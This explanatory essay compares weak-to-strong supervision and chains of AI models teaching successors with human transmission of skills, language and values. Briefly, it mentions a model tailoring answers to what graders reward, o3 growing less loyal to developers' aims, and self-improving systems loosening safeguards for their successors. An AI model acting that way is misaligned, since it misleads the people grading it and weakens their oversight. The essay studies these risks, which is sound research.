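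Reasons may also help children and models in different ways. A child can hear an explanation, think it over and decide that it is fair, which is how reasons are supposed to help with acceptance. Fine-tuning makes a model more likely to produce the explanation, whether or not the explanation is convincing. The benefit for a model may come from the information the explanation adds. Without an explanation, an example of an AI declining to blackmail someone fits many rules, including "never mention an affair". An explanation about coercion rules most of them out. On this reading, reasons help a model mainly with the first step, working out what its teachers meant.

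Understanding what the elders want should get easier as heirs become more capable. About 30% of the children in the 1988 survey were wrong about their mother's party, but a strong model can usually state what its developers want. Nothing in these studies suggests that more capable heirs also adopt those views more easily. The more educated children were no more loyal, and o3 became less loyal as training improved its abilities, though neither result shows that greater ability was the cause.

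Researchers could look for this problem in a weak-to-strong student by combining the two methods. They would train a strong model on a weak model's labels, then teach one copy that graders reward the true answer and another that graders reward agreement with the labels. If the second copy began repeating the weak model's mistakes, the student's earlier success would have depended on what it expected graders to reward.

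## How wide the gap is and how many steps cross it

Human heirs usually surpass their elders by a modest amount. Simon scored about 20 points above his parents on the parts of ASL he had corrected, and a daughter who becomes a better mathematician than her father can still follow most of what he says. The gaps in machine experiments are often much wider, and the gap between people and a future model could be wider still, so patterns seen in families may not hold there. Developers could divide the gap into small steps, with each model teaching one that is only slightly more capable, but each added step could introduce more mistakes.

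### When the supervisor falls further behind

Burns and colleagues found that a wide gap between supervisor and student did the clearest harm in chess. Performance gap recovered (PGR) could exceed 0.4 when the two were close in size. It was near zero with the smallest supervisors, and for any given supervisor it fell as the student grew.

PGR can fall as students get larger even when the larger students play no worse. Students of the smallest supervisors scored about the same whatever their size, while their ceiling kept rising. Suppose a supervisor solves 20% of the puzzles, and a medium student and a large one both reach 30%. If their ceilings are 40% and 70%, PGR is 0.5 for the medium student and 0.2 for the large one, because the large student has more ability that the labels fail to bring out.

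On the language tasks, PGR rose with the size of the student, so a wide gap isn't always harmful. This may be because pretraining had given GPT-4 clearer representations of ethics and sentiment than of chess, where the best move has to be calculated, but that is a guess that nobody has tested.

In *Co-Supervised Learning*, Liu and Alahi (2024) varied the gap while keeping the student the same. They had AlexNet supervise a DINO image model, and retrained AlexNet's final layer for different lengths of time to produce better and worse supervisors. PGR was high when the supervisor's accuracy was close to the student's ceiling of 74%, and it fell steadily as the supervisor got worse. A worse supervisor also makes more mistakes, so the experiment can't separate the effect of a wide gap from the effect of bad labels.

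Size alone is a poor measure of the gap. In *Contrastive Weak-to-strong Generalization* (2025), a student with 7 billion parameters improved more under a supervisor of its own size than under one with 1.5 billion. But it also gained more from a 3-billion supervisor than a 3-billion student gained from a 1.5-billion one, though the size ratios were about the same. Lu and Liu (2026), in *Strong Teacher Not Needed?*, used smaller models as teachers during pretraining. Every smaller teacher they tried made their 8-billion student worse at predicting text like its training data, but smaller teachers still helped on unfamiliar text and practical tasks.

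The teaching method may matter as much as the gap between teacher and student. In *Scaling properties of same-family on-policy distillation*, Bao, Li and colleagues (2026) used a model with half a billion parameters to teach mathematics to larger ones. Reinforcement learning had made the small model an expert for its size, but it still solved only 39.8% of the test problems. Usually, a student model learns by copying the teacher's solutions. In *on-policy distillation*, the student writes its own solutions, and training rewards each token to which the teacher assigns a higher probability than the student does.

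One round of copying the teacher before on-policy distillation lowered the final score of a 3-billion-parameter student by 6.6 points, a 7-billion student by 15.7 and a 14-billion student by 19.4. Copying had pulled every student down to near the teacher's score, and the later distillation did not make up the loss. Without the copying, the same teacher raised the 14-billion student from roughly 72% to 77.7%. A teacher of the student's size raised it to 87.3%, so the small teacher produced a little over a third of the gain that the larger one did.

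People may show a similar difference, though Bao and colleagues don't make the comparison. An old piano teacher who can no longer play a difficult piece well can still help a pupil improve by commenting on the pupil's playing. The pupil would do worse by copying a recording of the teacher's attempt.

### Crossing the gap in small steps

*Bootstrapping* replaces one large step with several small ones:

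1. The smallest model labels questions, and researchers fine-tune a somewhat larger model on its answers.
2. The larger model produces new labels for the next model up.
3. They repeat this until they reach the largest model.

Long before anyone tested the idea on language models, alignment researchers had proposed that people align a system only slightly more capable than themselves, then use it to align a more capable one.

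Burns and colleagues tried bootstrapping in chess, using two intermediate model sizes and three rounds of training. It raised PGR, especially for the largest students. Students' accuracy kept rising as the gap widened, whereas it had levelled off when they were trained in one large step. Bootstrapping improved results only slightly in preliminary experiments on the language tasks, and it did not improve them in reward modelling. Burns and colleagues suggest that chess benefited because wide gaps did the most harm there. In the other two settings, PGR had risen or stayed about the same as the gap grew, so there was little to gain from narrowing it.

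The same reasoning can be put in terms of error. *Chain-based Distillation for Effective Initialization of Variable-Sized Small Language Models* (2026) studies chains that run the other way, from large models to small ones. It proves that the final student's error is at most the sum of the errors that the separate steps add. Whether small steps help therefore depends on how fast the error grows with the size of a step. Here are three invented cases for a gap of width 4:

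| Error added by a step | One step of width 4 | Four steps of width 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Square of the width | 16 | 4 |
| Equal to the width | 4 | 4 |
| Always 2, whatever the width | 2 | 8 |

The chess experiments by Burns and colleagues look like the first row, while the mathematics experiments by Bao and colleagues look more like the last. Bao and colleagues ran chains that started with the half-billion-parameter model and either went through every intermediate size or skipped some. They compared each student with one taught directly by the smallest model. Uzunoğlu and colleagues made the same comparison in chess, with and without the trust functions that keep only a teacher's more reliable labels.

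| Task and final student | Taught directly by the smallest model | Taught through a chain |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, 3 billion parameters | 61.4% | 60.4% |
| Mathematics, 7 billion | 72.7% | 70.0–71.3% |
| Mathematics, 14 billion | 77.7% | 76.8% |
| Chess, all labels, 14 billion | 38.1% | 39.1% |
| Chess, trusted labels, 14 billion | 44.1% | 48.2% |

The differences in mathematics are small, and Bao and colleagues trained each student only once, so any single difference could be due to chance. But all five chains did worse than direct teaching, and longer chains did slightly worse than shorter ones. Three more chains using a different training objective also did worse at every stage.

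The intermediate models were better at mathematics than the original expert but taught less well. A 1.5-billion-parameter model in the middle of the chain solved 53.0% of the problems, against the expert's 39.8%, yet its 3-billion-parameter student scored lower than the one the expert taught. Bao and colleagues suggest that each step passes on only some of what the expert learned through reinforcement learning. The 1.5-billion model's higher score would then come mostly from abilities its larger student already had. If so, a chain can lose what the first teacher could teach even as each model scores higher than the last.

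In chess, trusted labels made the chain much more useful. Its advantage over direct teaching grew from 1.5 points for a 4-billion-parameter student to 2.1 for an 8-billion-parameter student and 4.1 for the largest. Part of that 4.1-point advantage came from having a better final teacher, since an 8-billion-parameter model teaching the largest student in one step got it to 46.1%. The chain also had outside help, since each round's trust function learned from puzzles with known solutions.

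### Moral reasoning one stage above a child's own

Psychologists studied step size in the 1960s, when they tested Kohlberg's claim that people move through the stages of moral reasoning one at a time. In a 1966 experiment, Elliot Turiel identified the stage at which each of a group of seventh-grade boys usually reasoned. An adult then discussed moral dilemmas with them, giving arguments on both sides. Some boys heard arguments one stage below their own, some one stage above and some two stages above. When Turiel tested them again, the boys who had heard arguments one stage above had shifted the most toward the reasoning they heard. The shifts were small, and critics questioned how much they showed.

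Lawrence Walker ran a larger version in 1982 and got a different result. Children who heard reasoning two stages above their own progressed about as much as those who heard reasoning one stage above, so the children could apparently use a lesson that was too advanced for them. In both groups, the children who advanced moved up only one stage.

In both experiments the teacher was more advanced than the learner, the reverse of weak-to-strong supervision. The experiments provide evidence only about how large a step a learner can take, and Walker's result suggests that the learner may limit the step whatever the teacher does. They are not evidence that a strong student needs a teacher only slightly weaker than itself.

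### A language that grew as children learned it

Nicaraguan Sign Language is the best-documented human case of a chain that gained something at each step. Deaf Nicaraguans had little contact with each other before the 1970s. A school opened in Managua in 1977 with 25 deaf pupils, and by 1983 it and a new vocational school together had more than 400. Teachers tried to teach lip-reading and spoken Spanish, mostly without success. The children had no sign language to learn, so they made one out of gestures while they were on the buses and in the playground. Each year's new pupils learned it from those already there.

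Senghas and Coppola (2001), in *Children Creating Language*, compared 13 signers who had joined by 1983 with 11 who joined later. Each watched a two-minute cartoon and told the story to a deaf friend. The researchers looked at signs made to one side instead of in front of the chest, a shift that established sign languages use for grammar. For example, if "see" and "pay" both move toward the signer's left, that can show that someone saw and paid the same man.

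| | Joined by 1983 | Joined later |
|---|---|---|
| Shifts that linked signs to the same person or thing, per verb | 0.63 | 0.88 |
| Other shifts, per verb | 0.48 | 0.40 |
| Units of meaning signed per minute | 194 | 234 |

The later group linked signs this way more often, but did not use more shifts of other kinds. They also signed faster, despite averaging eight years of experience against the first group's fourteen, so incomplete learning alone does not explain the change. Only those who had joined by the age of ten used the linking shifts more than their predecessors had. These comparisons by age are rough, because there were about four people in each combination of group and starting age.

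Kocab, Senghas and Pyers (2022), in *From Seed to System*, followed another piece of grammar through three groups of signers, about a decade apart. They had 34 signers ask someone personal questions and counted how often they used six movements of the face and body, then did the same with 16 hearing people who didn't sign. A furrowed brow was rare among the hearing people. Among the signers, it was already the most common movement in the first group, increased sharply in the second and became a regular marker of questions. Senghas worked on both studies, but the two features are quite different, which makes it less likely that either result is a fluke. Kocab and colleagues add that older signers often didn't pick up changes that younger ones introduced.

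Hundreds of children, over several generations of pupils, did what Simon did at home. Unlike in Simon's case, nobody had a correct version of Nicaraguan Sign Language for them to recover, so there was no ceiling and PGR has no meaning here. The language became more systematic, which improves a language but would not always improve a value.

The later signers may even have misread the earlier ones. Someone in the first group could sign "see" and "pay" toward the same side without meaning the same man. Senghas and Coppola report early results from a further study in which only the second group treated a shared direction as limiting who was meant. The younger signers found a rule in their elders' signing that the elders did not intend. This is harmless in a language, because the younger signers soon agree with each other. If a series of models did this to a principle such as "avoid harm", each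 could apply the principle more consistently than the last while moving away from what people meant by it.

### Tools that improve and skills that disappear

In 2008, Christine Caldwell and Ailsa Millen ran a laboratory experiment with chains of ten people. Each person watched earlier members of the chain at work, then made either a paper plane to fly as far as possible or the tallest tower they could build from dry spaghetti and modelling clay. Results improved steadily along the chains, with later planes flying further and later towers standing taller. Designs were also more alike within a chain than between chains, so people were building on what they had seen.

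Every builder in these chains could check their work against something outside the chain, by seeing whether the plane flew or the tower stood. The chains show how much ordinary learners can achieve with good feedback. But as in the wheel experiments in Lille, later people were no more capable than earlier ones, so the chains don't show what happens when each person is much more capable than the one before.

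Joseph Henrich argued in 2004 that skills can also decline as they pass from one generation to the next. Rising seas cut Tasmania off from mainland Australia more than 10,000 years ago. When Europeans arrived, about 4,000 people lived there, with a simpler set of tools than people on the mainland had. Bone tools and fish bones disappear from the archaeological record several thousand years after the separation. Henrich's explanation was that the population had become too small to maintain its skills.

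In his model, everyone in a new generation tries to copy the most skilled person in the previous one. Most fall short, but a few do better by luck or insight. The average change in skill per generation is:

change = −α + β × (0.577 + ln N)

Here α is how far a typical copy falls short, β is how much copies vary, and N is the number of people learning from one another. A larger population is more likely to include someone whose lucky copy beats the original, and the next generation copies that person. Skill grows when N is above e^(α/β − 0.577). With β set at 1, the threshold depends on how hard the skill is to copy:

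| Typical shortfall (α) | People needed to keep the skill |
|---|---|
| 5 | about 83 |
| 7 | about 616 |
| 9 | about 4,550 |

These values are invented. They show how an island of 4,000 people could improve its simpler tools while losing a harder one.

Many archaeologists dispute that this happened in Tasmania. Dwight Read argued in 2006 that the number and complexity of hunter-gatherers' tools depend on the environment and how people get their food, and that population size explains little. Others think Aboriginal Tasmanians gave up fish because hunting seals and getting other fatty foods was a better use of their effort. Ian Gilligan has linked the decline of bone tools to clothing, since people may have used bone points to make warm clothes, which they needed less after the ice age. On these accounts, Aboriginal Tasmanians dropped some tools because the tools were no longer worth the trouble.

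Krist Vaesen and colleagues made a broader criticism in 2016. They found little evidence that population size explains past changes in technology, and they questioned the assumption that learners seek out the best expert. Children in many societies learn mainly from their parents. If most Tasmanians did too, population size would have mattered less than Henrich's formula implies. Henrich and his colleagues defended the models, and the dispute continues.

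An archaeologist who finds that a tool has vanished can't easily tell whether people forgot how to make it or decided they were better off without it. Someone comparing the first and last models in a chain would have the same trouble telling whether a missing value was lost or rejected.

### What decides whether a chain gains or loses

Suppose each heir keeps 95% of an elder's value. The loss is barely noticeable after one step, but after ten steps about 60% remains (0.95^10). If each heir keeps 99%, about 90% remains after ten steps.

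This calculation assumes that the losses are independent, so that each step removes 5% of whatever is left, and that nobody restores anything. If every heir drops the same 5%, such as an obscure rule that none of them understands, the loss happens only once and 95% survives. One loss can also make another more likely, as when an heir forgets the reason for a rule and the next heir then drops the rule itself. In that case, less than 60% would survive.

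Having several teachers can nearly stop the decline. Imagine a value made up of many separate parts, in a large population where each learner has two teachers chosen at random. Each teacher fails to pass on 5% of the parts they hold, and the learner misses a part only when both fail. If p is the share of people who hold a given part in one generation, the share in the next is:

1 − (1 − 0.95p)²

The share of knowledge retained starts at 100%, falls to 99.75% after one step, and then settles at about 99.7%, however many steps follow. This result assumes that teachers fail independently and that their mistakes are omissions. If a teacher passes on something false, the learner has to decide whom to believe.

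Experiments suggest that the number of teachers matters. In 2014, Michael Muthukrishna and colleagues, including Henrich, ran ten-step chains in which people learned to edit an image. Those who could learn from five members of the previous generation improved over the chain, while those who had only one did not. In chains that tied difficult knots, people with five teachers lost skill more slowly.

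Some machine methods use several weak supervisors for the same reason. Liu and Alahi start with one general supervisor and then add specialists, an approach they liken to human education across many disciplines. The method isn't told which specialist to trust on a given picture, so it picks the one whose answer is closest to the student's current guess. It also drops labels that look unreliable because the models disagree. This outperformed a single teacher by more than 15%. However, the method relies on the student's guesses being roughly right. If a guess were wrong, the method would pick the specialist that shared the mistake.

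*Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts* (Jeon, Sobotka and colleagues, 2025) found that plain weak-to-strong training often left students worse than their supervisors when the data differed from the supervisors' training data. The paper's method learns how much weight to give each supervisor as the student trains. It gave more weight to the more accurate supervisors and did over 30% better than other methods on unfamiliar data. This matters for a long chain because each new model is likely to encounter situations that its predecessors did not.

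Outside correction has an even larger effect in the arithmetic. If the earlier single chain keeps 95% at each step, and something outside it then restores a fifth of whatever is missing, the surviving share levels off at 0.2 ÷ (1 − 0.8 × 0.95), or about 83%, instead of falling toward zero.

The corrector then determines where the chain ends up. *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification* (2025) analyses a model repeatedly retrained on its own outputs after an outside verifier removes the bad ones. In the long run, the model's performance settles at the level set by the verifier's knowledge, and a stricter verifier only gets it there sooner. If the verifier is biased, the model ends up with the same bias, regardless of its initial knowledge.

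Without outside correction, a chain may drift toward what its learners already tend to believe, as the theorem about chains of Bayesian learners predicts. Text that earlier models wrote would not correct this drift if it contained the same mistakes. For values, correction would mostly have to come from people, who would need to examine each new model directly. If they compared each model only with its immediate predecessor, they could approve ten successive losses of 5% without ever seeing a large change.

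Researchers have tested only short chains so far. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey of AI systems that improve themselves, cites evidence that alignment can shift over a limited series of updates and treats the effect of longer series as an open question. It also notes that these systems may change how they choose and test their successors. A safeguard that worked for one generation might be less strict in the next, so developers would have to test both the safeguards and the models at every step.
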